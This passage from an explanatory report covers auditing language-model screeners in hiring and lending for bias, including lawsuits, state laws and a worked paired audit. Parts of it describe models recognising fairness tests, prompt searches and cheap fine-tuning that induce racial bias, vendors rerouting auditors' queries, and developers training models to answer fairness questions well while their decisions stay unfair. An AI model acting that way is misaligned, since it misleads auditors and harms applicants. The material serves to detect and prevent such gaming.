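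A lender that copies a language model's explanation into the letter could easily break this rule, since models in the study by Agarwal and colleagues sometimes cited a credit history that the prompt didn't contain, or gave only "Other" as the reason. The problem is harder to spot in the janitor's case from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where the model's output cited doubts about his income only in the version that called him Caucasian. A letter citing those doubts would be specific and would match the model's reasoning, but it would omit his race, which changed the result. To be accurate, the letter would have to include his race and so admit to illegal discrimination.

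A lender can test a stated reason for a rejection, such as a high debt-to-income ratio, by changing that factor and rerunning the application. If the application is rejected again, that doesn't prove the reason false, because two problems may each be enough for a rejection. The lender then has to change both together. These checks are worthwhile because, as Freedman and Toni found, a model's stated reason is often not the one that led to its decision.

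A lender can check the letter more easily if a conventional model makes the decision and a language model only writes the letter. The lender can calculate how much each factor contributed to the score and compare the letter with the results.

Employers have no general duty under Title VII to explain a rejection. But if an applicant sues for disparate treatment and presents a basic case, the employer must offer a legitimate reason, which the applicant can try to show is a pretext. A stated reason such as Todd Baker's military background could hurt the employer if the tool had accepted the same résumé under another name.

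### Bank guidance and the Earnest settlement

Bank regulators expect banks to control "model risk", the danger of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. In guidance issued in 2011, they told banks to have people independent of a model's developers check its design, data and results, and to keep monitoring the model in use. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI, so it covers a bank's conventional credit score but not a language model that recommends loans. Neither version sets a test for discrimination, which ECOA and housing law still govern.

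States can enforce their own lending laws. In July 2025, for example, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its automated underwriting. One input to its underwriting model was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that using this rate led to fewer approvals and worse terms for Black and Hispanic applicants, that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, and that some rejection letters gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes and document how it oversees them.

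A language model could cause the same problem even if no one chose a college's default rate as an input, because the college's name alone can change the interest rate, as it did in Cook and Kazinnik's experiment.

### Can applicants sue the company that makes the tool?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and says he received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday argued that it wasn't his employer, but the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of its clients, which would make it an "employer" under the discrimination statutes (Maynard Nexsen, *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*). In July 2024 the court dismissed his intentional discrimination claims but let his disparate impact claims proceed, according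 to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

In May 2025, the court allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The central question is whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on that group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII doesn't affect this claim. Workday, however, argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share, HR Dive reports. The age allegation was still in the case in June.

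The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. On procedural grounds, she dismissed a claim made for Asian American applicants. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

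Workday denies the allegations and says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the disability claim, because software that counts employment gaps when judging qualifications can still exclude people who were ill. To settle the question, the plaintiffs need records of whom the software recommended and rejected, which Workday or its clients hold.

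The plaintiffs in Kistler v. Eightfold AI are trying to get applicants closer to such records without having to prove discrimination. Eightfold scores job candidates for employers, and Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) says it uses a proprietary large language model to do so. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company in California in early 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on companies that compile reports about people. According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), they argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report. They also sued under California's investigative reports law and its unfair-competition law.

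A class action under the Fair Credit Reporting Act alleges that Eightfold gathered personal data without the necessary disclosures or consent, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). If the plaintiffs are right that the act applies, applicants would be entitled to know about the report, see what it contains and dispute mistakes. An applicant who sees a score still can't tell whether another name would have raised it, but many applicants' scores together could show a pattern. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

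### What the states require

None of the state laws in the table requires an employer to run a bias audit, unlike New York City's.

| State | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | No AI with discriminatory effects in employment; no zip codes as stand-ins for protected groups; notice that AI is in use | Not required |
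| California | Hiring regulations in force since October 2025 | No discriminatory automated systems; employers keep their data for four years | Not required, but counts as evidence |
| Colorado | Due to apply from January 2027 | Notices, explanations and human review for important decisions, including hiring and lending | Not required |
| New Jersey | Rules adopted in December 2025 | Ban on unjustified disparate impact in areas including hiring, housing and lending | Not required |
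| New York State | Signed in December 2025 | Express ban on unjustified disparate impact in employment | Not required |
| Connecticut | Hiring notices due from October 2027 | Notice of the tool, its purpose and the data it uses | Not required, but counts as evidence |

Colorado came closest to requiring tests. Its 2024 law would have made companies assess high-risk systems for discrimination risk every year, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Illinois requires notice but has no final rules on how to give it. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that the state had postponed its rulemaking as of June, and they give October 2027 as the date for Connecticut's hiring notices. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, writes that the Connecticut act took effect in October 2026, so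 its parts probably start at different times.

California Governor Newsom signed four bills on AI at work in September 2026, according to Giella. One mainly concerns notice of layoffs but also orders a study of how AI affects hiring. From January 2027, separate state privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people before using automated tools for decisions such as hiring.

In these states, an employer that skips testing may still be liable for effects it never measured. But Hall warns that an audit's data could support an applicant's claim. Hall suggests that employers consider audits under legal privilege, which can keep the results out of court. An employer that follows this advice may fix its tool, but applicants and outside researchers will probably never see the results. Employers in California and Connecticut have a reason to be more open, because they can use good testing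 in their defence.

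## Which evidence should decide when statements and decisions disagree?

If a model's statements endorse equal treatment but its decisions differ for matched applicants, an auditor should rely on the decisions. Those are what affect applicants, and a model's answers about fairness are poor predictors of its decisions. Researchers and regulators disagree on the harder questions of which decisions to examine, whether fair decisions are enough, and whether statements deserve any weight.

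### The case for paired audits

Gaebler and colleagues propose paired audits as a practical way to carry out the bias audits that laws increasingly require but seldom define. Their best argument is that differences in qualifications can explain a gap between real applicants, but not a gap between copies of one application. An employer can also run a paired audit before its tool has rejected anyone.

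The main weakness of testing decisions is that a test covers only some of the conditions a model will meet in use. Karvonen and Marks found models that were nearly fair under a simple prompt but had gaps of up to 12 points under a realistic one. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that coded exclusionary language in a job advertisement led models acting as recruiters to score racial groups differently, and it proposes testing such variations before deployment.

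Limited coverage weakens a pass much more than a failure. An 8-point gap under an employer's own prompt affects that employer's applicants even if the model shows no gap under other prompts. A pass applies only to the prompts, jobs and signals tested.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. The models called a request a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when it had contained four copies of one file, compared with 2% when the files had differed in quality. An auditor should therefore keep matched copies in separate sessions.

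### The case for results from real applicants

New York City's law comes closest to putting real results first, since it lets auditors use test data only when there are too few historical records. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that established audits generally rely on numerical disparities such as the city's impact ratios. The argument for such comparisons in *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) is that they estimate how a system's decisions affect people in the real world.

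Real applications also contain details an auditor wouldn't think to vary in a test, such as unusual careers, dialects and employment gaps. Disparate impact often shows up only in decisions on real applications. If recruiters make the final choice, the results also reflect their influence.

Outcomes for real applicants reflect both the model's behaviour and differences between the applicants, and the two can cancel out. If the Black applicants for a job are better qualified on average but the model marks down résumés with Black names, the impact ratio could be 1.0 even though some applicants lose interviews because of their names. A good ratio is therefore not grounds for dismissing a failed paired audit. A bad ratio doesn't prove disparate treatment, but it gives the auditor a reason to examine the criteria the model applies.

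Real results also take time to collect. By the time an employer has enough records to audit, the tool may have rejected thousands of people, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Even then, many applicants don't state their race, and the numbers for a single job may be too small to interpret.

### Should auditors also look inside the model?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that fair outputs aren't enough. In addition to testing outputs, they would analyze the model's internal representations and test whether its decisions stay fair under hostile prompts and after further training. They suggest that regulators could ask vendors to show that injecting the difference between the model's internal representations of two groups doesn't systematically change its decisions.

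Their best argument is that small changes can turn a fair result into a biased one. They had a second model search for prompts that would lower approvals for mortgage applicants with Black names without openly asking for racial bias. They ran the search four times and tested the best prompt from each run on 500 new pairs. One prompt led Gemma-3-12B to approve 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. That prompt told the model to consider names when judging an applicant's social credibility. Another gave nearly the same instruction and produced a gap of 21.6 points. The two prompts that didn't mention names produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 points. The researchers also made the model strongly biased by training just 5,888 added parameters, which cost less than a dollar in computing.

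But a paired audit of the altered prompt or model would find these gaps without access to the model's internals. Internal evidence would add more if it predicted which fair-seeming models would most easily develop such gaps, a question Tripathy and Buckmann leave to future research. Their proposed requirement would also need a limit on the size of the injected difference, since the differences that reversed nearly all approvals were far larger than any a name would cause.

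A model shouldn't fail an audit only because it encodes race, but the finding justifies testing more prompts. Internal evidence is more useful once an auditor has found a gap, because altering the model's representation of race can show whether that representation contributes to the gap.

### Do principles and reasons deserve any weight?

The deciding evidence should be the reasons reported for each decision. *Can AI Judge You?* treats the faithfulness of a screener's reported assessments as a separate compliance requirement, because the law may entitle applicants to an explanation. Under its standard, an assessment must be consistent with the résumé, the screening rules and any authorised exception, which an outsider can check, but it doesn't have to describe the model's internal computation.

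Suppose a screening model rejects a nurse for lacking a licence that her résumé lists. If the model makes the same mistake for every group, a paired audit, which compares applicants who differ only in group, would find no gap. The nurse would still have a legitimate complaint because the explanation is wrong. When a paired audit does find a gap, an accurate list of the rejected applicant's weaknesses can't excuse it. An auditor should therefore report wrong explanations and gaps between groups separately.

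The case for stated principles is much weaker. They show whether a model can state the right norm, which matters if recruiters ask it for advice. They may also suggest a fix, which is to instruct the model to follow the norm it states. This worked for GPT-4 Turbo's loan approvals but failed in more realistic hiring tests.

Giving statements more weight would also create a bad incentive. A developer can train a model to answer questions about fairness well without changing how it screens applicants. If auditors gave credit for good answers, developers would have an easy way to improve their audit results.

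### Which evidence suits which purpose?

| Purpose | Start with | Then add | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding legal liability | A paired audit for disparate treatment; real results for each job or loan type for disparate impact | What the company knew, and whether its criteria predict job performance or repayment | Accepting the model's principles as a defence |
| Approving deployment | A paired audit with the real prompt and cut-off | Tests of competence and of written reasons; real results after launch | Treating a pass as permanent |
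| Locating a cause | Paired audits that change one part of the prompt or file at a time | Changes to internal representations, where possible | Asking the model and stopping there |
| Choosing a repair | The same paired audit on each possible repair | Tests with other signals of group membership, and of competence | Retesting only the signal that the repair removed |

To assess liability for past decisions, the auditor needs the model version and prompt that the company used at the time. If the company kept neither, a paired audit of its current tool is only indirect evidence. No real results exist yet for the future decisions that an approval would cover.

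An average gap between groups is too coarse to test an individual complaint. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking individual hiring decisions by changing the applicant's group, and treating the result as evidence for a human reviewer, not as a verdict. It is hard to decide how much the result must change to trigger a review. A low threshold sends reviewers many sound decisions, while a high one misses harmful ones, and a threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another. With a language model, the auditor also has to run each version of the application several times, because a single changed decision may be random.

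A statistical finding isn't a legal one, either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes the factors it detects only as candidates for further audit.

### What to conclude when the evidence conflicts

| What the auditor finds | What the auditor may conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fair words, skewed decisions | The model treats applicants unequally under the tested prompt. Its words neither excuse this nor prove deceit. | Withhold approval or suspend use, find the cause, repair it and retest. |
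| Unfair words, fair decisions | The model passes under the tested prompt but may give recruiters or loan officers discriminatory advice. | Repeat the question in other words, test prompts that leave more to the model's judgement, and don't use it for advice. |
| Fair decisions, but the reasons cite group membership | The model registered the group. This doesn't prove that the group changed a decision, and an average may hide effects in some jobs. | Separate remarks that dismiss the group from those that use it, then rerun those files without the signal. |
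| Fair decisions, group-sensitive internals | The model encodes the group, but nothing yet shows that this affects applicants. | Approve if the other tests pass, try more prompts, and retest after any change. |

Mentions of an applicant's group membership are the easiest of these results to misread, because a model may bring up the applicant's background only to dismiss it, as Grok 4.1 Fast often did. Removing signs of that background from the file and comparing the results is safer than telling the model not to mention it.

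"Fair decisions" in the table means that the audit was able to detect a gap large enough to matter and did rule one out. A test on 50 pairs that finds no significant gap doesn't meet that standard.

### A worked audit

An insurer wants a language model to screen applicants for call-centre jobs. In the prompt, the insurer describes its culture and tells the model to advance about 40% of applicants. The example and its results are invented.

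Before testing, the auditor records the model version, prompt and settings, and chooses Black versus White names as the main comparison. The auditor also sets a margin of 2 percentage points, so the screener passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within 2 points of zero. This margin is a judgement, and no law sets it.

The number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.645)^2\, d}{m^2} = \frac{13.0 \times 0.12}{0.02^2} = 3{,}900$$

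Here $m$ is the margin and $d$ is the expected share of discordant pairs. The auditor assumes $d$ is 12%, about the share that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-oss-120b. The value 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and 1.645 gives a screener with no gap a 90% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple the required sample. The auditor rounds up to 4,000 past applications and makes two copies of each.

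Finding a large gap takes far fewer pairs. If 18% of pairs were discordant, about 300 pairs would usually be enough to detect a gap of 8 points. An auditor can therefore test in stages, with a stricter threshold for the early ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* started with 200 applications and doubled the number at each stage. It also dropped factors that were unlikely to reach significance. Testing in stages and dropping these factors together saved about a third of the cost.

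The auditor first asks the model, in ten wordings, whether race should affect hiring, and it answers no every time. The auditor records the answers and continues with the plan. The table shows the results of the main tests, with gaps in favour of Black applicants.

| Test, 4,000 pairs each | Only the Black applicant advances | Only the White applicant advances | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Result |
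|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, simple prompt | 85 | 75 | 0.25 | −0.4 to 0.9 | pass |
| Names, real prompt | 520 | 200 | 8.0 | 6.7 to 9.3 | fail |
| Colleges, after deleting names | 300 | 180 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.1 | fail |
| Colleges, after changing the procedure | 186 | 170 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.3 | pass |

An auditor who stopped after the simple prompt would have approved the screener. Under the real prompt, it advances 44% of applicants with Black names and 36% of those with White names. The impact ratio is 0.82, so the screener would also pass the four-fifths rule. The gap favors the same group as the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, and Title VII forbids it just as it forbids a gap favoring White applicants.

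Next, the auditor replaces one White name with another in the same files to check how many of the 720 changed decisions could be random. This changes 400 decisions, 204 in one direction and 196 in the other. Random changes therefore probably account for about 200 decisions in each direction in the main test, which leaves about 320 that favour Black names.

In the 720 discordant pairs, the model's written reasons mention only skills, which are the same in both copies, so the bias is unverbalized. The auditor reads a sample of these reasons by hand because automated readers make mistakes. The one in *Biases in the Blind Spot* matched human judgement in 84% of cases.

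The auditor removes parts of the prompt one at a time to find the cause. The gap is still 7 points without the company description, but falls to 1 point without the 40% limit. The limit probably exposes the bias by creating more borderline decisions, but the insurer can't interview everyone, so it has to keep the limit.

The auditor found that, with this model version and prompt, the race suggested by a name affects who advances, with an 8-point advantage for Black names, and that the written reasons don't mention this. The auditor recommends against deployment. The tests don't show that the insurer intended the difference, or what the impact ratio would be among its real applicants.

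The insurer first tries to repair the problem by deleting names and pronouns from each file before the model reads it. Another name swap would show almost nothing because the model no longer sees names, so the auditor takes 4,000 new applications and adds the kind of college affiliation that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race. The gap between racial groups is 3 points, so the repair fails.

For the second repair, the model checks each required qualification separately, and ordinary software selects applicants from the results. The auditor again tests on fresh applications, because a repair may work only on the applications used to choose it. This time the screener passes. The estimated gap is 0.4 points, and the interval rules out a gap of 2 points. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise set margins in advance and checked whether their data could rule out gaps of that size.

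Before approving the screener, the auditor repeats the test for sex and removes required qualifications from some files to check whether the model detects the gaps. The second check is essential with this repair because one model in *Can AI Judge You?* missed most such removals. The approval covers one model version, prompt and cut-off, and the insurer has to monitor real results for each job after launch.

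### What access do auditors need?

The insurer gave its auditor the real prompt, thousands of applications and as many queries as the tests required. Outside auditors seldom get all of this, and companies often resist giving access to a model's internals because they want to protect trade secrets.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested which resources help auditors most. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the audited model they could see. In one task, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, on a scale where predictions run from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals reduced the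 error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

Access to the model's internals mattered more in another task, where auditors had to detect manipulation. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the decisions did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect. With full access, the average score rose to roughly 0.7. Both tasks used very small models with five inputs, so the figures may not apply to résumé screeners.

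A vendor could cheat a hiring audit in a similar way, by sending the auditor's queries to a fairer model than the one its customers use. Internal access would help detect this, but other checks are easier. An employer can let the auditor submit invented applications through its normal application page, or rerun a sample of logged decisions to see whether the results match.

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detectors on four language models. With full access, the detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had learned from, but only 0.67 on new types. They are therefore too unreliable to certify that a model's statement about race is sincere, even if a language model can be sincere.

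Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules set access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. To measure a decision gap, an auditor should first ask to run a large number of queries on the exact system in use. Better sampling may reduce that number. *AgentFairBench* cites a method that reached a target error with up to 40 times fewer queries than a standard approach.

Audits of real results depend more on good records than on querying the model. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of systems that predicted reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that removing or blurring personal details to protect privacy could make group comparisons unreliable. Letting auditors analyse intact records in a secure setting may therefore work better than sending them heavily edited copies. With edited copies, a company can appear cooperative while providing data too poor to reveal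 a disparity.

A company that builds a recruitment system is responsible for complying with the EU AI Act even when only the supplier of the underlying model has the necessary technical details, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions for these companies. The questions help a company collect evidence but don't measure bias.

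The AI Act will require the two companies to have a written agreement. In it, they could guarantee an auditor enough queries to the exact model version and require the supplier to give notice before changing that version.
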